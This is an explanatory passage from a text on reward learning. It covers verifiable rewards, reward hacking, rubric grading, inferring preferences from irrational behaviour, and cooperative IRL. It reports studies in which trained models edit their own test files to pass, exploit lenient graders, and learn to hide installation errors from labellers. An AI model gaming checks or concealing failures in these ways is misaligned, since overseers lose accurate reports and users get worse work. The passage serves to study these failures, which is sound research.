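For some tasks, engineers can write a program to compute the reward instead of fitting a reward model. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code on a set of test cases. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It returns to written rewards, so the language model learns from whether its answers are correct rather than from people's judgments of them.

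In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a language model to reason this way. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Each response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each response's reward with the average for its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

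If all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

DeepSeek started from a model that had no supervised fine-tuning and trained it for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

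The researchers used no neural reward model for these tasks, whether for final answers or for individual steps, because they had observed that such models are prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models to fix this would have taken more computing resources and complicated training. A comparison with a known answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so the policy can train against it for much longer.

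The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was good at reasoning, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward made the language more consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

DeepSeek also wanted the final model to be helpful in general conversation and to avoid harmful responses. No fixed test exists for either, so the researchers trained two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek's previous language model judged the helpfulness pairs, so the helpfulness model learned people's preferences only indirectly. The language model judged each pair four times, with the responses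 in random order, and the researchers balanced the lengths of the better and worse responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

Even with these precautions, the policy could still exploit the helpfulness model. In one run, its reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell. A rising reward can therefore hide a loss of ability, though this run doesn't show whether people would have found the responses less helpful. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

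### A test is also a proxy

Gao and colleagues distinguished the gap between a reward model and its labels from the gap between those labels and what people want. A checkable reward closes the first gap because training uses the test result directly instead of approximating it, but it doesn't close the second. In CoastRunners, for example, the game computed the score without error, but the boat trained on that score circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

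In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy exploits a flawed test. In their Countdown-Code task, a model receives an arithmetic puzzle, an empty solution file and a test file, and must return both files with the test unchanged. The training reward runs the returned solution against the *returned* test, so a model can earn full reward by rewriting the test. The researchers measured true performance by running the solution against the original test.

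Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, then trained it on the flawed reward. The model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. A KL penalty made little difference. The model cheated in more than 96% of cases at all three penalty strengths, including zero. Their explanation is that the penalty adds up small differences in token probabilities, and a response with an edited test can reuse most of the tokens of an honest response.

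This experiment shows that an automatic check can fail in the same way as a bad reward model, with the reward rising while the policy gets no better at the real task. It doesn't show how often ordinary tests fail, because the flaw was easy to find and the researchers had put it there on purpose.

A sound test can also leave out things that people care about. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing every test case. Human programmers usually fix a bug with a small change, and the prompt told the model not to rewrite everything from scratch. The trained model still rewrote the programs. Its versions passed the tests, but a programmer who wanted a small correction would have had to read a whole new program.

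### Adding demonstrations to a test

To fix both problems, Damani and colleagues combined the test with a reward inferred from demonstrations. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator alongside the policy, as GAIL does. The policy's reward is

$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the test}\,] \times D(\phi(y), x),$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects the parts or features of the response that the discriminator sees. The first factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A response therefore has to pass the test to earn anything, and it earns more if it resembles the demonstrations.

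Multiplying the test reward by the discriminator's score works better than adding them when the test has a loophole. Suppose honest attempts pass the test 20% of the time and get 0.5 from the discriminator, while attempts that edit the test always pass but get only 0.05. Adding gives cheating 1.05 and honest attempts an average of 0.7, whereas multiplying gives cheating only 0.05 and honest attempts 0.1. In Countdown-Code, the product did much better than the sum. In program repair, where the two rewards conflict less, the choice made little difference.

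VARL reduced cheating in Countdown-Code to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to what the researchers achieved by training on the original test. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to use cheating to identify the policy's outputs. About 10% of the demonstrations contained an edited test, so the method didn't need perfect examples. The demonstrations came from a language model, although the method is meant to learn from people.

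In program repair, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did, while keeping its edits about as small as human programmers'. Training only on the discriminator kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. Edit size is visible in every demonstration, while correctness is much harder to learn from examples.

The third experiment was on short stories, which have no correct answer, so the reward came from a language model that judged whether the policy's story was better than a human one. When the policy was trained on this judge alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL kept the tone and style closer to those of the human stories and raised the win rate against them from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge. The judge-only policy won slightly more often, so VARL gave up a little measured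 reward to keep the variety.

VARL still requires someone to choose the discriminator's input. When the discriminator was given whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The method also requires a usable test and a fair number of demonstrations. Damani and colleagues don't claim that it will always prevent cheating, and it would probably not help if a cheating response looked just like an honest one.

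### Rubrics scored by a language model

Open-ended tasks can also be rewarded using a rubric, or weighted list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses against a separate rubric for each prompt and trained policies on the totals. Compared with using a judge that gave a single overall rating, their best version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

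The language model that grades responses can misjudge whether they meet a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such mistakes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and a panel of three leading language models checked the grades. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

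With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training.

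The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. A policy can learn to exploit each of these mistakes without getting better at medicine.

A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the strong grader, language-model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding claims tended to raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence for this explanation as correlational.

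The researchers also looked for a way to tell when to stop training without scores from a panel. They compared the probability the policy assigns to its own rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of the peak. This comparison could make early stopping more practical, though it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

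### Which tasks still need a learned reward

A checkable reward is a better choice than a learned one when the check captures nearly everything that matters and the policy can't tamper with it. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with thorough tests come closest to meeting both conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise says that the usefulness of checkable rewards depends on having a correct answer to check against.

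Other tasks have no such answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) considers a system that rewrites search queries for specialised documents. Only an expert can judge whether a new query is good, because that depends on regulations and on an institution's own terminology. Experts don't have time to rate every attempt, so the paper proposes having them explain their ratings of a small sample and turning the explanations into a rubric. The method checks the rubric against other expert ratings, then combines it with automatic measures of what the search retrieved.

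Advice, explanation, conversation and creative writing have the same problem, and so does the readability of a program that passes all its tests. A model has to stand in for human judgement in these cases, whether it is a network that outputs a single score, a discriminator or a language model with a rubric. The choice of model affects the result. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, changed only the language model that applied it, and found meaningful differences between the trained policies.

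## What if people do not choose the way the model assumes?

If people don't choose the way a model assumes, the inferred reward can be wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Some errors in the model are harmless, such as misjudging how often people make random mistakes. Errors are dangerous when the model overlooks that people regularly choose something other than what they most want, because it then treats their mistakes as preferences. Behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so every method must make an assumption about how well people choose.

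### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

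Suppose someone in the two-state world always goes to B and stays there. At least three explanations fit.

| How the person chooses | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 0 | 1 |
| Always takes the worst action | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to B whatever the reward | anything | anything |

A helpful assistant should take the person to B if the first row is right and to A if the second is. If the third is right, the assistant cannot tell from the person's behaviour where to take them.

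Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how badly an assistant can do when it does not know the reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

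### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

When the choice model is correct, watching a person in a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward, but it doesn't help here. If someone swaps the controls, a person who prefers B and chooses well will press "stay" in A to reach B, and so will a person who prefers A and always chooses the worst action. Minimising $-R$ is the same as maximising $R$, so the two people behave identically in every environment.

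Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
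2. A planner that always outputs this policy, together with a reward of zero everywhere, adds only a few lines to the policy. This empty explanation is about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs in the true planner and the true reward also takes only a few lines, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their argument for this to programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest program.

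They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the empty one, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the reversed explanation remains even if that claim is wrong.

### Assumptions that people share

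One could object that nobody believes people always choose the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we need assumptions that rule this out. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

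Assuming that people mostly act in their own interest rules out the reversed reward, but it doesn't determine whether a particular choice is a mistake. People disagree about this too. Slovic and Tversky (cited by Armstrong and Mindermann) found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

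Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites here and lead to the same action, but they involve different calculations. To use this evidence, an observer would have to know what the processes in a real person's brain represent.

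### Learning people's biases from many tasks

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

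They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 mazes. One demonstrator was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of those six. The planner was a neural network that took a maze and a reward function and produced a policy.

In the version with known rewards, the researchers gave the network the rewards for 7,000 mazes and fitted it to the behaviour in them. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in 1,000 other mazes. In the other version, they trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

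| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The last row seems to illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the optimal starting point, the inferred rewards were almost useless, but the method predicted behaviour better than the one that started from an optimal planner. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the other method.

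The neural network also planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards earned between 87.5% and 98.9% for the six demonstrators without noise, more than with either learned planner. They conclude that imprecise planning lost far more reward than learning the biases gained, but this was true only without noise. For two of the noisy demonstrators, the exact planner earned less than 10%, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%. In these experiments, ignoring random mistakes could reduce the reward much more than ignoring systematic ones. None of the demonstrators was a person, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

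### Temptation and false beliefs

Researchers can instead build a particular bias into the choice model. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Ordinary discounting can't explain this, because it shrinks both amounts by the same factor for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting explains it by dividing a reward that is $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. At $k = 1$, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, while $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4. The person therefore prefers to wait for the $110 when both rewards are a month away, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

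*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines this kind of discounting with possibly false beliefs. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. A model that allows only for random mistakes has to treat her route as noise. The paper's model can infer that she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. She might also not have known about the closer branch, so the model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and impatience.

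They then compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated possible explanations for routes like Alice's. Temptation got the highest rating. In another, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

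The diner in these experiments was imaginary and had no true preference to recover, so the results show that the model's inferences can somewhat resemble people's, not that either are correct. The 54% is also only a narrow majority. Building the wrong bias into a model can also be harmful. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

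A known bias can even help the observer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, while an overoptimistic person risks the hole to go towards the larger reward, revealing which reward is larger. People can also be bad at a task because they are still learning it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone whose choices improve over time. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

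### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Learning from comparisons also depends on a choice model, which usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, but most people would probably prefer the second.

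They propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how much return the actions lose compared with the best possible actions:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

In the two-state world, a one-step clip of leaving B has a reward of 1 but a regret of $10 - 9.1 = 0.9$. A clip of leaving A has a reward of 0 and no regret. With $\beta = 1$, someone who judges by reward prefers the clip of leaving B 73% of the time, while someone who judges by regret prefers the clip of leaving A 71% of the time.

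To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, explaining the rewards as amounts of money. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave the participants' answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but with 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. Some of the comparisons came from an extra round of collection intended only to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

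The regret model has its own weaknesses. It assumes that people can recognise the best action. Computing regret also requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate it. They tested people's preferences in only one game.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but engineers interpret their answers as being about reward. In the two-state world, a reward model fitted to one-step clips would then assign 0 to each correct action and −0.9 to each mistake. These values differ from the true reward only by potential shaping, so they lead to the right policy but, like the earlier shaped reward, fail if someone swaps the controls.

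The distinction matters less for a chatbot that gives a single answer. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, but parts of a conversation may not.

### Judging without seeing everything

Labellers may also judge correctly from what they can see but miss something important. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a labeller sees observations $o_1$ and $o_2$, forms beliefs about what happened in each case, and compares the expected returns:

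$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_2]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

A standard reward model fitted to these choices learns how good each trajectory looks to the labeller. Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −10 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. A labeller who sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −1. The labeller therefore prefers it to the visible error, and training on such choices rewards the assistant for hiding errors. This preference would disappear only if the labeller thought a hidden failure was at least 50% likely.

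A labeller can also be too suspicious. If the labeller takes silence as a sign that the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that these are the two basic ways for such training to go wrong. Suppose that each state always produces the same observation, that the policy that looks best isn't optimal, and that the optimal policy doesn't look best. Then, compared with the optimal policy, the one that looks best must make labellers overestimate it more, give up true reward to make them underestimate it less, or do both. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it fits the same judgements.

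Engineers could correct for the missing information if they knew what labellers believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where the standard method failed every time. The corrected method found the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The labeller's choices therefore revealed only an average value for the two cases, and no amount of feedback could separate them. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there. They also knew exactly what their simulated labellers believed, which they would not know about real ones.

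### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for when a wrong choice model still leads to a good enough reward. Let $f$ be the assumed model, $g$ the way the person really chooses and $R^*$ the true reward. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The error is tolerable if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would under some reward equivalent to $R^*$. Their result applies only if inference with the assumed model would give an equivalent reward when that model is correct, and it covers only behaviour that is possible under the model.

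Whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on what the reward is for. If we only need the right optimal policy, the Boltzmann-rational model passes the test for any pattern of mistakes in which, in every state, the person sometimes takes each action but takes the best one most often. For example, a person in the two-state world might go from A to B 60% of the time and stay in B 99% of the time. The learner would wrongly infer that a mistake in B is 11 times as bad as one in A, but it would still learn to go to B and stay there.

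Now suppose we need the reward to rank every policy correctly, perhaps because training will stop before it reaches the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ by a positive scale factor, by potential shaping, or by how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes. Only the scale factor affects Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing $\beta$. A wrong $\beta$ is therefore the only harmless error. Under the model that assumes perfect choices, no error is harmless even when we only need the optimal policy, because every reward with the same optimal policies predicts the same behaviour.

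This explains why temptation is so damaging. Someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, an example from Evans and colleagues, usually takes the action they would like to avoid. Assuming the wrong discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 3 two steps later. The later prize is worth 0.75 to them now, so with $\beta = 1$ they take the smaller one 56% of the time. An observer who knows that the smaller prize is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later one is worth 0.93. If both prizes are then available immediately, an assistant that uses this estimate will choose the smaller one.

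### When labellers like longer answers

A preference for longer answers can be just as harmful in comparison data, and it is hard to detect because it can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose labellers treat every extra 100 words as worth half a point of quality. Then 62% of the time, they will choose an answer that is 1 point worse but 300 words longer. A reward model trained on their choices will learn quality plus a length bonus, and it will also correctly predict new comparisons by the same labellers. A preference for answers that agree with the labeller's own opinions would work the same way.

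Judges in the summarisation experiments described earlier showed signs of such biases, favouring copied sentences and longer summaries. Engineers can balance the lengths of the better and worse responses, as DeepSeek did, to keep a reward model from learning that longer is better, but they can do this only for features they already suspect of swaying judges.

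## Is inferring a reward function the same as inferring human values?

A reward function that correctly predicts people's choices isn't the same as what they value, though it may be a good summary of what they want in one task. Some researchers have hoped to extend such summaries until they cover everything a helpful machine needs to know. The main objections are that some goals don't fit into a reward function, that preferences leave out people's reasons and disagreements, that a single score hides uncertainty, and that a policy trained on a reward may pursue something else.

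### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell, who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, has argued that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his view, a machine should instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behaviour.

The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan without asking is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first, and the owner approves the plan only when it is good, the average rises to 6. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 2 would gain nothing by asking, or by letting its owner switch it off.

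*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game. The paper points out that a robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers from watching a person as its own. If it watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee, adopting that desire would make it try to get coffee for itself, when its aim should be for the *person* to get coffee.

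The game has two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$. Its parts are the usual states, transitions and discount factor, a set of actions for each player, and a reward function

$$R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ describes what the human wants. At the start, chance picks $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. The players then act, watch each other's actions and receive the *same* reward at every step. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants, and the human does best by helping it to find out. Neither needs a special bonus for teaching or learning.

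### Why an expert's demonstration can be a poor lesson

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way can be a bad way to teach, even when the person knows the robot is running an IRL algorithm.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The robot watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

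| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make far too many staples. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 in the first round but show the robot that the two items are worth nearly the same, which gains them about 4 in the second. When both players act optimally, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

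The researchers also tested teaching on a grid map with a simulated person and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The teaching demonstrator chose a trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

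The first term is the demonstrator's own reward. The second penalizes the demonstrator for showing the robot feature totals $\phi(\tau)$ that differ from $\phi_\theta$, the totals expected under the true reward. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of this penalty. This demonstrator visited both high-reward areas.

Over 500 random reward functions with three features, the robot's return fell short of the best possible by an average of 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With ten features, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3. But teaching reduced the squared error in the robot's estimate of the ten weights only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot could act well on the map without having learned the person's reward function.

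### The reward-modelling agenda

The game assumes that people know their own reward function, which they usually don't. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that anyone who could observe their reward function could give it to the robot. They also note that the robot's performance depends on its initial beliefs about $\theta$, so the designer has to specify those beliefs instead of a reward.

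Their alternative is reward modelling, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They count IRL as one way of doing this, but not always a convenient one. For example, it is easier to tell a robot to make coffee at eight every morning than to make coffee at eight for several days while the robot watches.

The agenda depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning has been good at capturing concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. But the accuracy needed depends on how hard the policy will optimise against the model, as the experiments on over-optimisation showed.

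The other assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summaries fit this. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

Some outcomes are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. For these, the agenda proposes recursive reward modelling:

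1. Train an agent $A_1$ on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Use $A_1$ to help people judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, and train $A_2$ on their judgements.
3. Use $A_2$ to help judge $A_3$, and so on.

To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, a person would have to read a whole book for every judgement. Other agents could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People can judge this help more easily than the novel, so they can train the helpers first. If the helpers overlook some aspect of a good novel, the writing agent may handle that aspect arbitrarily. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by early agents grow or shrink over successive rounds of training, and they don't claim that their research agenda will succeed.

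### Preferences left in a room

Even a careful user won't mention everything that matters. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring the unstated preferences from the current state of the environment. For example, if Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle and the vase is still intact, she probably cares about it.

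Suppose that half of Alice's convenient routes would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 50% chance of surviving one trip, and if she does care, it almost certainly survives. Finding it intact after one trip therefore about doubles the odds that she cares. If it survives ten independent trips, the odds rise about a thousandfold.

The algorithm applies this reasoning to every possible history. It starts from the causal-entropy model of a noisy demonstrator, and adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

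$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make the present state most probable, and combines them with the reward Alice wrote. In small simulated rooms, a robot told only to reach a door walked around the vase. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train. In another room, it had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and started harvesting.

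Some preferences don't affect the state of a room, so a robot can't infer them from it. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would take, it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. In a room where someone had used a battery to run the train, the robot couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked batteries. It did the right thing because putting another battery in the train made sense under both explanations. The method also needed a complete model of how each room works and a list of the features that might matter, so the paper presents it as a demonstration of the idea.

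### One task or everything a person values

Christiano distinguished two kinds of value learning. Narrow value learning means finding out what someone wants in a particular task, such as a tidy room with the vase intact. Ambitious value learning means finding out what the person values overall, well enough that a machine could act on those values for years without further guidance.

Shah wrote the Value Learning sequence, a series of posts, partly to deny that inverse reinforcement learning is a plan for the ambitious version. In a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for applying IRL outside simple simulations, he said that he and his colleagues weren't even investigating a plan to run IRL and get "the one true utility function". Another participant replied that Russell's articles seem to describe such a plan. Shah agreed that they sound like it but doubted that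 Russell held that view, since Russell's argument depends on the machine remaining uncertain.

Researchers currently build reward models for the narrow version. Leike and colleagues say they want to communicate a user's intentions for the task at hand, and they set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine them. A chatbot's reward model fits this description less well. It scores one response at a time, which is narrow, but the responses may be about medicine, politics or a user's marriage. People's answers to questions on these topics depend on much of what they value, even if developers only meant the reward model to learn which answer is better.

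### Goals that a reward cannot express

Both versions assume that a reward function can express what a person wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption for rewards that depend only on the current step. It described a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each type includes tasks that no such reward captures. Examples include using the same action in both states of the two-state world and always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction it is.

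Such tasks aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in almost every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or determines that none exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

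- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers X to Y still does when each option comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
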